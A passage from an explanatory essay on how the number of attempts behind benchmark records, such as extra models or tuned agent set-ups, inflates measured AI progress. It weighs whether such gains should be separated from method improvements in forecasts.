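A rise from 10 to 100 equally good models within a year would multiply the record by another 1.5. In that year, ability that doubles every six months would multiply it by 4, so on a logarithmic scale the extra models would add a little over a quarter of a year's real growth. If the standard error were a factor of 2, they would add almost half. The interval that METR publishes for each model gives the actual standard error. Luck could distort a horizon trend with wide intervals far more than it could distort the ECI, where a year of progress is about seven times the standard error of the leading score.

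A tenfold rise in real contenders every year is implausible, since each one is a separately trained leading model. Agent set-ups and prompts are much easier to multiply. If an evaluator tuned them for each model and kept the best, the attempt count could grow quickly even without new models.

### Is a gain from more attempts a real gain?

Suppose the correction shows that a third of a trend came from extra attempts. Researchers disagree about whether to subtract it.

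One argument for counting the gain from extra attempts is that users benefit from it. In the invented benchmark, the second year's winner is 3.9 points better because developers looked at more versions, and everyone who uses it gets that improvement. Arena's operators defended private testing on these grounds. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) gives the condition for this argument: validation scores, which are used to choose a version, must predict test scores. Training more models then produces a winner that also does better on the test. In the paper's experiments, this link appeared when versions differed in their hyperparameters. Where the link is weak, picking the best validation score is close to picking at random, and extra attempts add little.

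The same paper also supports the other side, because it calls the number of experiments an important explanatory variable that usually goes unreported. If two teams report 72% but one needed ten times as many attempts, their methods are not equally good. Dodge and colleagues argue that a comparison that ignores this can't be reproduced, since a group with a smaller budget may find that the other method scores higher.

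The disagreement is sharpest over forecasts. In the invented example, the record rose by 12 points in a year, so a straight line would put it at 84% a year later. Suppose that typical attempts improve by another 7.2 points. If the number of attempts again grows tenfold, to 1,000, the expected record is 82.8%. If developers stay at 100 attempts a year, it is 79.2%. Both figures are below 84%, even though typical attempts improve as fast as before. The gain from making more attempts is real, but repeating it takes ten times as many attempts and yields less.

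A good reply to this is that more attempts and better methods contribute to each other. In Yin and Wang's model, each attempt can build on the best solution so far, so when a wide search finds a better version, everyone else can start from it. On the nanoGPT speedrun, the agents' recipes combined methods that people had found through many failures. Some of the rise in the typical attempt's score is therefore a delayed result of earlier searching, and a correction that credits the whole rise to better methods understates what attempts contributed. Cutting the number of attempts could also slow the typical system's improvement, after a delay.

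Researchers already make a similar split for computing power. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* separates the gains of leading models into a part from more training compute and a part from better software, and estimates that software improvements cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. The gains from larger training runs are real, but a forecaster has to know how long companies can keep paying for them. Forecasters should separate out the gains from more attempts in the same way, though attempts are harder to count. Outsiders can estimate the compute used to train a model from its size and hardware, but they can't tell from the released model how many other versions were discarded.
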